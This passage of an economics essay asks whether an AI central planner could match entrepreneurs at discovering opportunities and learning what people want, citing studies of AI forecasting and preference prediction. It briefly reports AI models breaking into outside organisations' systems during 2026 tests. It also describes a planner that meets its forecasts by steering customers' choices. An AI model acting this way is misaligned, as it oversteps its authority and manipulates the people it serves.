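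## Whether an AI planner could make the discoveries itself

A superintelligent planner could find the scrapyard without thinking of scrapyards first, by comparing every surplus material on record with every use on record. With 10,000 of each, there are 100 million pairs. A person who spent a minute on each pair would need about 800 working years, while a thousand copies of an AI that took a second per pair would finish in little more than a day. Kirzner's man with the telephone couldn't search for a fact he didn't know he was missing, but a planner that checks every pair doesn't need to know beforehand which one matters.

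Machine search can therefore replace alertness in finding price gaps and idle stock. But there are about a trillion ways to combine two materials with one use, and checking them all would take the same thousand copies about thirty years. The records also describe steel by grade and length, because buyers usually ask about those, but a sculptor might want it for the pattern of its rust. Beyond the simplest cases, the planner has to judge where to look and what to record.

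### Can a machine be alert?

Several writers in the Austrian tradition deny that a machine could make these discoveries. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli bases this denial on a distinction between three kinds of agent. An active agent, such as a speed camera, responds to fixed conditions in a fixed way. A reactive agent, such as a chess program, chooses its own means to a goal that somebody else gave it. A proactive agent sets itself new goals. Martinelli argues that only individual humans are proactive, because governments take their goals from their members, and AI systems take theirs from developers, users or training data.

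In one of Martinelli's examples, an entrepreneur decides to buy copper abroad. That decision makes ship traffic in the Suez Canal relevant to her, though nothing in her surroundings had marked it as important before. He thinks managers and algorithms working under a plan can't make new facts relevant in this way, because the plan has already fixed their goals.

His own account of entrepreneurs weakens the contrast. He writes that they generally aim for profit and create "proxy goals" to reach it. Buying copper is one such proxy goal, yet when a machine invents means to a given end, he calls that reactive. An AI given the task of finding better uses for resources could also decide to import copper, and it would then have the same reason to watch the canal, even if its final aim came from a developer rather than an upbringing.

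Current AI systems already adopt intermediate goals that nobody intended. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that during tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents are not a good reason to put an AI in charge of an economy, but they count against Martinelli's claim that AI systems are bound to execute their instructions.

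Martinelli responds in a footnote to the objection that a future AI might be proactive. He argues that human-level general AI is probably impossible in principle, because people cannot model anything as complex as the human mind. But engineers don't need a model of the mind to train an AI system, just as they didn't need a theory of driving to train a self-driving car. And if he is right, there will never be a superintelligent planner, so he rejects the question of whether one could make the discoveries itself instead of answering it.

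Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, bases his argument on a distinction between information and knowledge. Information is the stock of facts that people already have. Knowledge requires judgement, and people create it by acting in a particular situation. AI can process information, but Davidson argues that it can't produce knowledge because it learns from past data: "AIs are backward looking where entrepreneurs are forward looking". Other economists had written that planning would need a machine able to think outside the box, which Davidson argues AI can't do.

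Entrepreneurs have no data from the future either. The woman who buys land for a hotel reasons from the tourists she has already seen. The useful question is how far a mind can reason from old facts to new conclusions, and Davidson's evidence on this is out of date. He cites a 2023 study that found language models could not generalise beyond their training data, but the study used small models trained on simple mathematical functions.

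According to Taylor, an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results in the summer of 2026, with proofs that others could check independently. The results impressed and frightened mathematicians.

A theorem resembles an unnoticed opportunity, since everybody had the axioms but nobody had seen what followed from them. So these proofs are good evidence that a machine can notice what all the experts have overlooked. But mathematics has plenty of questions that people already consider worth answering, and others can check a proof as soon as it exists, while the founder of the first ride-sharing service had neither advantage.

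The evidence is much less favourable to AI where nobody has defined success in advance. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

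METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes people. In the original version, that length doubled every four months. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

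Designing a useful evaluation is closer to entrepreneurship than proving a theorem is, because the designer has to notice what is worth measuring. Models are weaker at such work because developers improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. This method works for code and mathematics, but less well where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm. A machine, like an investor, seems to need a record of successes and failures to develop good judgement about what is promising.

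These results concern the models of 2026, and a superintelligent planner would by definition be much better. None of the arguments that an AI planner could not make the discoveries itself identifies something a machine could never learn to notice. The claim about unnoticed opportunities is therefore a good objection to a planner that only solves equations, but a weak one to a planner that can also explore. But if judgement comes from experience, the planner could acquire it only as fast as real ventures produce results.

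### Simulation and trial

The casting firm expected each mould to last for 1,000 gates, but at full speed the moulds cracked after 400. A planner could have predicted this by simulation only if its model included whatever makes moulds crack.

Suppose the planner tests a mould at a slow pace and finds that each gate uses up a thousandth of its life. A simulation based on this figure will predict about 1,000 gates, with some scatter because no two moulds are identical. It leaves out the fact that a mould working at full speed has no time to cool. If b is the error caused by the missing heat and σ is the scatter between runs, the average of n runs will typically be wrong by

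√(b² + σ²/n).

With b = 600 gates and σ = 100, a single run is wrong by about 608 gates and the average of a million runs by 600, because the extra computing removes the random scatter but not the bias b.

A superintelligent planner would know a lot about heat and metal fatigue, and it might well have included both in its simulation. In much of engineering, models are already good enough to replace most trials, and a better engineer could replace more of them. But the planner can't learn from its own simulation that something is missing, so it has to cast some gates and compare them with the simulation's results.

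Test castings need not be expensive. The planner could run one mould at full speed until it cracked. For 8,000 euros, plus metal and wages, it would learn most of what the casting firm learned by going bankrupt. The firm could have run the same test, but a central authority could order thousands of them at once and share the results with everybody.

Some trials are slow for reasons that intelligence can't remove. A coating that should last twenty years takes twenty years to test fully, although heat and salt spray can speed up the testing. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the search for drugs while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether better institutions and testing on computers could shorten the trials. Testing a drug on a computer raises the same problem as the moulds, because the result depends on how well the model represents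 the body.

Large internet companies can test ideas easily, and their results show how often informed people guess wrong. They show a new version of a page to a random group of users and compare the group with everybody else. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke, writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2017, reported that about a third of such experiments at Microsoft had good results, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10 to 20 per cent had positive results, even though somebody had thought each idea worth testing. The rates may be higher for new products, because years of earlier tests had already improved these pages. A test also counts as a success only if it improves the measure the company has chosen.

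An AI might guess better than Microsoft's staff. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this for AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They gave their system pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better in experiments it could not have seen in training. The system, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 that could also look up papers, chose correctly in 77 per cent of 1,585 pairs. On pairs about language processing it scored 64 per cent, while 25 human experts scored 49 per cent, about chance. Models without the special training also did no better than chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a system built today would probably score higher.

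Suppose one idea in five works, and a planner's forecasts are right for 77 per cent of the good ideas and 77 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it would try 154 good ones and 184 bad ones. The success rate among the ideas it tries would rise from 20 to 46 per cent, but it would reject 46 good ideas. If its forecasts were right 95 per cent of the time, it would try 190 good ideas and 40 bad ones, and reject only ten good ones. Better forecasts greatly reduce the number of trials a planner needs, but it could stop running trials only if its forecasts were nearly perfect.

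### What competition adds to experiment

One of Microsoft's tests shows how a single authority can miss a good idea it already has. Kohavi and Thomke write that in 2012 a Bing employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines. Managers, with hundreds of ideas to consider, gave this one low priority. Nobody tested it for more than six months, until an engineer noticed that it needed very little code and launched a test. The change raised revenue by 12 per cent, worth more than 100 million dollars a year in the United States alone.

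People at Bing had noticed the idea, but nobody who could act on it believed in it. In *Opportunity Discovery, Entrepreneurial Action, and Economic Organization*, Klein (2008) argues that economists should understand entrepreneurship as judgement instead of the discovery of opportunities. In a market, many people with their own resources make such judgements, and a new design needs only one of them to believe in it.

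Suppose a good but neglected design needs only one backer and has a 10 per cent chance of convincing any one investor. If 20 investors judge it independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the design gets funded with probability 0.88. If the investors are replaced with 20 copies of one AI judge that share the same opinion, either all of them back the design or none does, so the probability falls to 0.10. The average number of backers is two in both cases, but with the copies the design gets no backers nine times out of ten and 20 the rest of the time.

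The planner can spread its bets by choosing at random. If the investors' decisions were pure luck, it could match them exactly by having each copy independently say yes with a 10 per cent chance. But an investor who backs a design often knows something about it, perhaps from working in a foundry or seeing a similar mould fail. So suppose that five of 100 neglected designs are good, and that each investor has only a 2 per cent chance of backing a worthless one.

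The 20 independent investors will fund 36 designs on average, of which 4.4 are good. A planner that could also afford 36 designs but had only one judge would fund the few that the judge approved and choose the rest of the 36 at random.

| Who decides | Chance that a good design gets money | Chance that a worthless design gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of one judge | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| One judge, plus a lottery | 0.41 | 0.36 |
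| 20 independent judges | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Randomising closes about 40 per cent of the gap between 0.10 and 0.88. To close the rest, the planner needs judges who disagree because they know different things. It could train separate models on different records, deploy them in different towns and prevent them from sharing information. This would help only to the extent that the models differed, and models trained mostly on the same text may share blind spots that nobody has thought to check for.

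Investors share blind spots too, because they read the same news and copy one another. If all 20 follow the same fashion half the time, and in those cases make a single shared decision with a 10 per cent chance of a yes, the probability that a good neglected design gets money falls from 0.88 to 0.49. The planner with its lottery would be almost as likely to fund it.

A superintelligent planner might not need the other judges. A single judge that recognised 90 per cent of good designs would beat the 20 investors and waste less money. But the planner would have to know it was this good, and it normally sees only what became of the designs it funded. A lottery would also help it estimate how many good designs it rejects. If it funds 100 of 10,000 rejected designs at random and three succeed, it is probably rejecting about 300 good ones. So even an excellent planner has a reason to pay for some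 ideas it thinks are bad.

An AI planner could also let people try things without asking permission. An engineer might receive a yearly allowance of materials and machine time and not have to explain how she used it. This is harder to allow when a failure would hurt others, as with the innovations Witt worries about, whose harm appears later. But markets need rules for such cases too.

Ending failed projects may be harder. Suppose a casting plant has already cost 8 million euros, needs another 2 million and will be worth 3 million once finished. Nobody should have started it, but finishing it now makes sense because the plant will be worth more than the remaining cost. A planner that always does what is best from now on will pay the extra 2 million. Project leaders who expect this will promise low costs at the start and ask for more later. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this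 a "soft budget constraint" and thought it explained much of the waste in socialist firms, which could count on a rescue.

More intelligence doesn't solve this problem, since each rescue is the correct decision when the planner makes it. In a market, investors often can't pay for a rescue because they have run out of money. (Banks and governments do rescue large firms, and the same bad habits follow.) A planner could copy this limit by committing to a budget it can't change. Or it could assign projects to AI managers that don't care whether their projects survive, if it knew how to make such managers and check that it had succeeded.

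### Innovation without private owners

Socialist economists have also asked how an economy without private owners would get new products and methods. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that shadow prices could guide inventors much as market prices do. In the earlier plan for heavy and light gates, a tonne of steel was worth 20 hours of labour, so an order for either design took the equivalent of 300 hours. Suppose a welder thinks of a third design that needs 7 tonnes of steel and 130 hours of labour. She can work out that it takes the equivalent of 270 hours without seeing the rest of the plan or explaining her trick to anybody, and then propose the design.

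The planner then solves the problem again with the same 84 tonnes and 1,320 hours. The best plan is now eight orders of the new design and 2.8 of the heavy one, for a total of 10.8 instead of ten. Cockshott has projected that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes, so a new method could enter the plan within a day.

In the new plan, however, a tonne of steel is worth only 10 hours of labour, half as much as before. An inventor who had spent the previous year looking for ways to save steel would have been relying on an outdated price. Shadow prices are accurate for small changes to the current plan but can mislead inventors about large ones. Current market prices have the same weakness, but a market also lets people bet on future prices, and the inventor could learn something from those bets.

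Murphy argued that planners who considered only a limited list of products would limit innovation to what they could imagine. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that engineers could work on products the planners have never considered, and that a breakthrough might lead the planners to consider them. This is a good reply as long as the engineers can get materials such as steel. A plan that assigns every tonne of steel to a known use leaves none for uses nobody has thought of yet, so the planner would have to keep a reserve and let others decide how to use it.

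Dapprich and Greenwood admit that they haven't explained what would motivate people to innovate. Nobody could own a share in a socialist enterprise, so they mention extra consumption goods and social norms as possible motives. They also cite Wenzel and Phelan, who argue that owners take appropriate care because they bear the losses. AI inventors might need no reward, which would make motivation less of a problem for a superintelligent planner than for the human economy Dapprich and Greenwood have in mind.

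Fikret Adaman and Pat Devine propose to spread decisions about innovation much more widely. Adaman and Devine (1996) accept the Austrian point that much knowledge is tacit and emerges through discovery. They combine it with the Marxist economist Maurice Dobb's older objection that firms in a market invest without knowing what other firms are about to do. In Adaman and Devine's model of participatory planning, people coordinate major investments before making them. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Entrepreneurship* (2002), they add that people put tacit knowledge into words through social processes, and that an entrepreneur doesn't have to be a capitalist. They want an organisation in which everybody can take part in entrepreneurial activity.

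Dobb's complaint applies to the two gate factories, since the city needed only one. If the firms had compared plans first, they could have saved the cost of a factory. But they would probably have built the casting factory, even though steel gates were cheaper, because the casting firm expected a cost of 55 euros a gate and the steel firm 60. Without a steel factory to bid up the technicians' pay, cast gates would have cost 67 euros instead of 69, and nobody would have found out that steel was cheaper. Coordinating in advance works better after a trial, such as running the single mould at full speed.

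Hodgson (2004), in *The Limits to Participatory Planning*, argues that every economy contains conflicting plans and needs some markets to deal with them. He finds that Adaman and Devine treat tacit knowledge and innovation inadequately and offer no clear criteria for where markets should operate. He also objects that people would have to submit all but the most trivial decisions to others, with little separation of powers. This last criticism is the most serious for innovation. A meeting can bring out what its members know, but it also gives them a chance to stop the one person who sees something they don't. AI could make such meetings quick and easy to hold without making the members more willing to let that person go ahead.

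### Markets inside the machine

A superintelligent planner could also try to reproduce the rivalry inside itself. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed something similar for ordinary software. They called it an agoric system, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Large programs consist of many parts, often called objects, which keep their own data and send one another requests. In an agoric system, an object can charge for answering a request, and it pays for the computer time and storage it uses. According to Agoric, a software company that continues this work, a companion paper sets out auctions in which objects would buy that time and storage.

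Suppose two programs inside the planner forecast how many gates the city will need. Other programs buy forecasts from whichever is more useful to them. The worse forecaster loses customers, can no longer afford computer time and stops running. Nobody has to decide centrally which forecaster is better, and a programmer with a third method can add it without permission as long as it earns enough to pay for its computer time.

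Lavoie, who had long criticised socialists for treating the market as a kind of computer, wrote about this work with Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh in a 1990 essay. "High-Tech Hayekians" describes programmers who turned to Hayek for ideas about organising large software systems and tried to make computers work more like markets. It compares the barriers that keep one object out of another's data to property rights. Miller doesn't see market-like computing as a way to rescue planning. Agoric published an interview whose topics include why AI hasn't changed the shortcomings of central planning.

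Whether a planner with a market inside it still plans depends on what happens when the centre disagrees with one of its parts. Suppose an internal team wants to spend its budget on a new casting method, and the central model predicts with high confidence that the moulds will crack. If the centre stops the team, a single judge is again deciding which ideas get tried. If the centre can't stop the team, no single authority decides how the economy uses its resources, and the arrangement is a market running on one owner's computers. In between, the centre could have the power to stop the team but choose not to use it. It would still be planning, since it would set the budgets and the rules, but its teams would be independent only for as long as it chose not to intervene.

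That restraint would be harder for a very capable planner than for a ministry. A minister who knows nothing about moulds has an obvious reason to leave the decision to the foundry. A planner that is right nine times out of ten will usually get better results by overruling its teams, but each time it does so, it loses a chance to discover a case where it is wrong.

An internal market also needs something outside it to determine who has done well. Davidson cites the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that a firm can't calculate the profit of any of its stages unless an outside market prices what that stage produces. Shadow prices weaken this objection considerably for intermediate goods such as steel, but it is stronger for final goods. By 1924, General Motors had built an elaborate system of internal controls and judged its divisions by their return on investment, but a downturn that year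 revealed that it had no reliable figures on how many cars people were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, had to set up reports from dealers and pay another company for data on new registrations. A planner's internal teams could discover on their own when a mould cracks, but they would need customers to find out what a blue gate is worth.

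## Whether wants can be known before people choose

A planner can learn in a foundry when a mould cracks, but not whether people would rather have a gate or garden chairs. From the production techniques, it can work out that the steel and labour for one gate would make three chairs. To judge whether the trade is worthwhile, it also needs valuations, meaning how much of one thing people would give up to get another. The economist Lynne Kiesling draws on Mises to make this point in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*.

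Valuations matter more, relative to production methods, as production gets cheaper. Suppose a gate costs 60 euros to make, and a planner wastes 12 euros by picking a method that costs 20 per cent more than necessary. If robots cut the cost to 6 euros, the same mistake wastes only 1.20 euros. But a customer who values a blue gate at 40 euros more than a black one still loses 40 euros of value if she gets the black one. The planner could cheaply send her both, but she can use only one because she has a single gateway.

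In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects land, energy and human attention to stay scarce even when intelligence is abundant. An AI could write a million songs overnight, but somebody would still have to decide which fifty a listener hears.

### Three kinds of unknown want

A man in a wheelchair can't reach the latch on a standard gate and would like a latch 80 centimetres from the ground. Although nobody has asked him, his want is as definite as the weight of the steel in a yard, and a planner can learn this by asking him or watching him struggle with the latch.

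The Sony Walkman is a harder case. According to a Cosmos Institute essay, Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, however portable it was. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. He launched the Walkman in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections. The essay concludes that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because the product partly created the preference.

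That is a fair criticism of surveys, but Morita also had evidence of what people did. He inferred that people who carried stereos to the beach would like smaller ones. They already wanted music away from home, and only the want for a Walkman was new. He therefore predicted a want before it existed, which counts against using the case to argue that nobody can. But people remember the case because he was right, and many founders have overruled their market research and lost their money.

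Other wants aren't settled until the person has to choose. A woman might be offered a job that pays 10,000 euros a year more, in a city three hours from her mother. A month earlier, she would have said in a survey that she'd take it. With the contract in front of her, she has to decide how much the money and the distance matter to her, and she may not have had a view on that before.

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published an experiment suggesting that an arbitrary number can affect what people will pay even for ordinary goods. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay it for various items, and then bid real money. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth bid about $56 on average, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Later replications have mostly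 found smaller effects. But to the extent that the effect is real, these students had no fixed valuation for a planner to find.

Their bids were still partly predictable to anyone who knew the digits. A want can therefore be predictable even if it forms during the choice. Buchanan overlooks this possibility in his argument about the omniscient designer, but a planner that relied on it would be predicting the effect of its own question.

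### What AI can predict about familiar goods

Language models predict the average reactions of groups fairly well when the questions resemble ones that people have often asked. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 survey experiments. GPT-4's predicted average effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.94 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training.

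Product surveys give similar results. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The researchers had language models play shoppers of given ages and incomes and write a sentence or two about each product, then converted the sentences into ratings. Surveys with few respondents are noisy, so two halves of the same human panel don't agree perfectly. The simulated ratings correlated with the human ratings about 90 per cent as strongly as the two halves correlated with each other. A conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys reached 65 per cent on the rest.

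These were ratings, and nobody had to buy anything. Two authors work for Colgate-Palmolive, which has an obvious use for the method. Still, a model of this type would already be useful to a planner deciding which of ten shampoos to make.

Predicting individuals is much harder. A "digital twin" is a language model that is given one person's answers to many questions and tries to answer new ones as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. Each person had already answered more than 500 questions. The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the twin's average error, expressed as a fraction of the answer scale.

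| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average miss on a scale from 1 to 7 | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.5 points | 0.20 |
| Age, sex, income and other demographics | 0.746 | 1.5 points | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.6 points | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.00 |

Knowing 500 things about a person barely improved predictions. The last column measures how well the twins predicted who would score higher than whom, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. On a typical question, even the twins' group averages were about as far off as a survey of eight or ten people.

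An earlier study by Park and colleagues, from 2024, had seemed far more successful. Its agents, built from long interviews with 1,052 people, matched those people's answers to a standard social survey about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Some of the gap between the two studies comes from the questions, because a model's training data includes a great deal about a famous survey. Peng and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested the tendency to stick with a default option, which their twins showed strongly in a classic version of the experiment and not at all in a newly designed one.

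Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether digital twins, language models made to imitate particular people, can predict who in a group will react unusually. They reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments with 2,058 people. In one experiment, on how wording affects choices, the average response shifted by 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins, which is reasonably close. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their individual responses and those of their own twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

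Choices about money and shopping show the same pattern. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gave models the profiles of 522 real people and had them simulate an experiment in which buyers set their own price. The models captured group tendencies reasonably well, but their accuracy for individuals was below 5 per cent. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the exact next action of online shoppers 26 per cent of the time, across 985 predictions for 15 users. This test is demanding because the next action could be a click on almost anything.

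Most of these models are a generation or more behind those of late 2026, and a planner with records of somebody's purchases over years would know more than a questionnaire can show. But Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results, and Wang and colleagues found that newer models improved some scores without reliably reducing the number of people a researcher has to ask.

How much a planner needs to know about people's wants in advance depends on whether it lets them choose. To stock a shop, it needs to know roughly how many people will want blue gates, because customers pick their own. Only a planner that delivers goods without letting people choose has to know which households want blue ones.

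### New goods

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, compared familiar and new product features. In each of five surveys, about 300 people chose repeatedly between toothpastes, laptops or tablets with different features and prices. The researchers used these choices to work out what each feature was worth to the participants. They then gave GPT-3.5 the same kinds of choice, before and after training it further on a survey of existing products in the same category.

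| Feature | People would pay | GPT-3.5 "would pay" | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride in toothpaste (familiar) | $2.90 | $9.30 | Close to people |
| Pancake-flavoured toothpaste (new) | About −$7.00 | More than zero | −$2.40 |
| Projector built into a laptop (new) | Less than a third of the model's figure | About $1,074 | Close to people |

A planner relying on the model without training on survey data would have made pancake-flavored toothpaste. With the training, the model correctly predicted whether people would like or dislike features the survey data didn't cover. This improvement did not carry over to a new product category. After training on data from laptop buyers, the model's predictions for most tablet features were worse than before. In a revision of April 2026, Brand and colleagues advise companies to use models to supplement human surveys, not replace them.

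Part of the gap was a weakness of GPT-3.5, an old model, since GPT-4o valued the projector about as people did without any extra training. But the results still fit what one would expect, which is that prediction works best for small departures from things people have already chosen, such as pancake toothpaste. The Walkman was further from anything on sale. The people in these surveys were also only imagining the new products, and someone who thinks a projector sounds worth 300 dollars may never use it.

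### A market for computer games

An AI might be good at making things people want even if it can't predict how much they'll pay. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *Creative destruction* between July and early September 2026, using a small market for computer games where people competed against an AI for buyers.

In the main study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks or a bat and ball, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game after each round. For the competing games, a language model wrote one set of instructions and sent it to the same agent. The model could not play the resulting game or revise it. In a second study, the designers were 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals. In a third, 549 people took part only as buyers.

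Buyers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price. If the price was below a buyer's maximum, she paid it and played the game; otherwise she kept her money and played the plain version. Buyers do best to answer honestly under this rule, because they may overpay if they name too high a figure or miss a bargain if they name too low a one. The designers received what the buyers were willing to pay.

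Buyers in the main study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. The AI also beat the professionals, by a smaller margin, and buyers rated its games as more creative. Telling buyers who had designed a game did not detectably change the AI's lead.

These results count against the idea that only humans can sense what other humans will enjoy. They also count against the case for many independent judges, because even the best human games trailed the best games from one model with one prompt. Hundreds of designers with different tastes might have been expected to produce at least a few better ones.

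The games were variations on old favourites, though, and people played them for about a minute. The AI had to please buyers but did not have to forecast what they would pay. The human designers did have to forecast this, and they were wrong. Amateurs expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals 17 cents more. Everyone learned which games were better because buyers tried them and paid for them.

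### Telling an AI what matters

Phelan (2020), in *Can Entrepreneurship Be Learned by Intelligent Machines?*, doubts that an AI could do an entrepreneur's job, partly because it can't put itself in a customer's place. He argues that no amount of data on buying trends would have let an AI predict demand for the iPhone, because Steve Jobs had to imagine how people would feel using it. Phelan was writing about the narrow systems of his time and allowed that a more general AI would be different. The game market suggests that his objection is already out of date for at least some products.

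Phelan's other reason is that a machine has no stake in its guesses. An entrepreneur who guesses wrong can lose her savings and her reputation, so she cares which guess she makes. A chess program pursues checkmate because somebody defined checkmate as winning, and in every AI task so far, he writes, "Humans tell the AI what to care about." He thinks an economy in which machines decided what was valuable would be a disaster. Kiesling quotes this passage to support her conclusion that AI cannot do economic calculation without human input.

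*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) proposes to make testable the claim that AI can't show entrepreneurial judgement, and concludes that events are now refuting it by any such test. The title compares the claim to the "God of the gaps", whom believers invoke only for what science hasn't yet explained. The comparison is a reasonable criticism of Phelan's argument from empathy, but it doesn't answer his point about goals, because a machine could judge very well how to reach an end that nobody wants.

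The usual reply is that people need not tell an AI what they value, because it can infer this from what they do. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described algorithms for this, called inverse reinforcement learning. The program observes a person's behaviour and searches for the goal that would make that behaviour sensible. A customer who pays 15 euros extra and waits three weeks for a blue gate presumably values the colour at least as much as the money and the wait. Such inferences can be more accurate than a person's description of herself. In the shopping study, Claude predicted people's actions better from a profile that the system had inferred than from the profile supplied with the data.

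One can't infer what people value from their behaviour without already knowing how they make mistakes. A man who buys cigarettes every morning and throws half of them away every night may enjoy smoking and worry too much about it, or he may want to stop and keep failing. Both explanations fit everything he does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one.

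Phelan is right that people have to supply something, but much less than a list of valuations. They have to tell the AI that what they want is what counts, and give it some idea of which of their choices they would stand by. The man with the cigarettes, for example, could tell it that he is trying to quit. The AI can learn most of the rest by observation.

### A planner that shapes what it predicts

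Inferring wants from behaviour also assumes that the planner isn't causing the behaviour. Suppose that, left to themselves, 50 of every 100 households would choose a black gate. The planner forecasts 80. It then puts black gates at the front of every showroom and makes customers wait six weeks for any other colour. 80 households choose black, so the forecast is exactly right. A planner that predicted 55 and changed nothing would have been off by five, and would look worse to anyone who compared forecasts with sales.

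A system trained to reduce the gap between its forecasts and people's choices can do so by improving the forecasts or, without any malice, by changing the choices. Its score is the same either way. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that social media recommendation algorithms have an incentive to change people's choices. An algorithm that maximises clicks benefits from making its users more predictable, because it can then choose better what to show them.

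Ruan argues that when AI systems persuade people and arrange their options while also serving them, people's choices are no longer independent evidence of what is good for them. A system can become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow." Its accuracy as a planner is then as much evidence of its power over customers as of its knowledge of them.

Companies shape wants too. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertising creates many of the desires that production then satisfies, so satisfying them shows little about whether people are better off. Hayek answered in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including their taste for literature, and that this doesn't make those wants unimportant. He added that no single producer can determine what people want, because each is only one influence among many. That was a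 decent defence of markets, but the second point doesn't apply to a planner that runs the showrooms, the advertising and perhaps the schools, because it has no competitors to influence people differently.

The planner could measure its influence on people's choices by leaving some households alone. If 80 of 100 households choose black in its showrooms and 50 of 100 choose black elsewhere, it has shifted the choices of 30. But the comparison doesn't show whether the shift was bad, since telling people that the blue paint contains lead would have had the same effect. One would also have to know whether customers mind how the planner changed their choice, and customers can't judge that unless they know what it did. The comparison gets harder as the planner influences more people, and if it has influenced everybody since childhood, no unaffected households are left for comparison.

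### Keeping the shops open

A planner can avoid much of this difficulty by letting people choose. Lange's board left consumer goods to the market, and other socialist proposals do something similar. Phelan describes a scheme by the economist Daniel Saros in which consumers receive points and spend them on goods that workers' councils list in a catalogue. He also mentions a suggestion that planners use web searches to estimate demand. Points are better evidence of demand because spending them on one good means giving up another, whereas people can search for things they are merely curious about.

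Planners who keep these markets concede that, to find out what goods are worth, they need to see what people actually choose when they have to give something up. This concedes part of the discovery reading, but not the need for private ownership of factories.

However, sales figures only cover products that have been offered for sale. A planner with perfect figures for 1978 would have had none for the Walkman, which didn't exist yet, and Sony's survey results were unfavorable. Somebody has to put an untried product on the shelf. Cheap production makes this easier, because a planner could offer 5,000 Walkmans in a few towns, see how they sold, and do the same with thousands of other inventions. People's limited attention would restrict these trials long before a shortage of materials did.

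A planner can't test some choices by putting them on sale. It can't build a small sample of a railway or try out a new city layout on a few hundred customers, and what people want from a neighbourhood depends on who else moves there. Sales figures also reflect how much money each person has, which the planner itself decides under most forms of planning. For large and lasting decisions, the planner will have to estimate what people would want without offering it to them first.

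### What people would want on reflection

Philosophers have long been drawn to the idea that what is good for someone is what she would want if she knew enough. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, you imagine her with full information and perfect reasoning, and ask what this improved self would want her actual self to want. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a proposal for a superintelligent AI in his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

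In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the AI knows the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but defeat his purpose. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on the purpose, and to go well beyond correcting simple factual mistakes like Fred's. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

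The AI would extrapolate everybody in this way and then look for agreement. It would act on the extrapolated wishes that converged and mostly hold back where they conflicted. It would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow outcome than to rule one out. Yudkowsky also wanted it to track how reliable each extrapolation was. One of his measures, which he called spread, is how far the result depends on chance.

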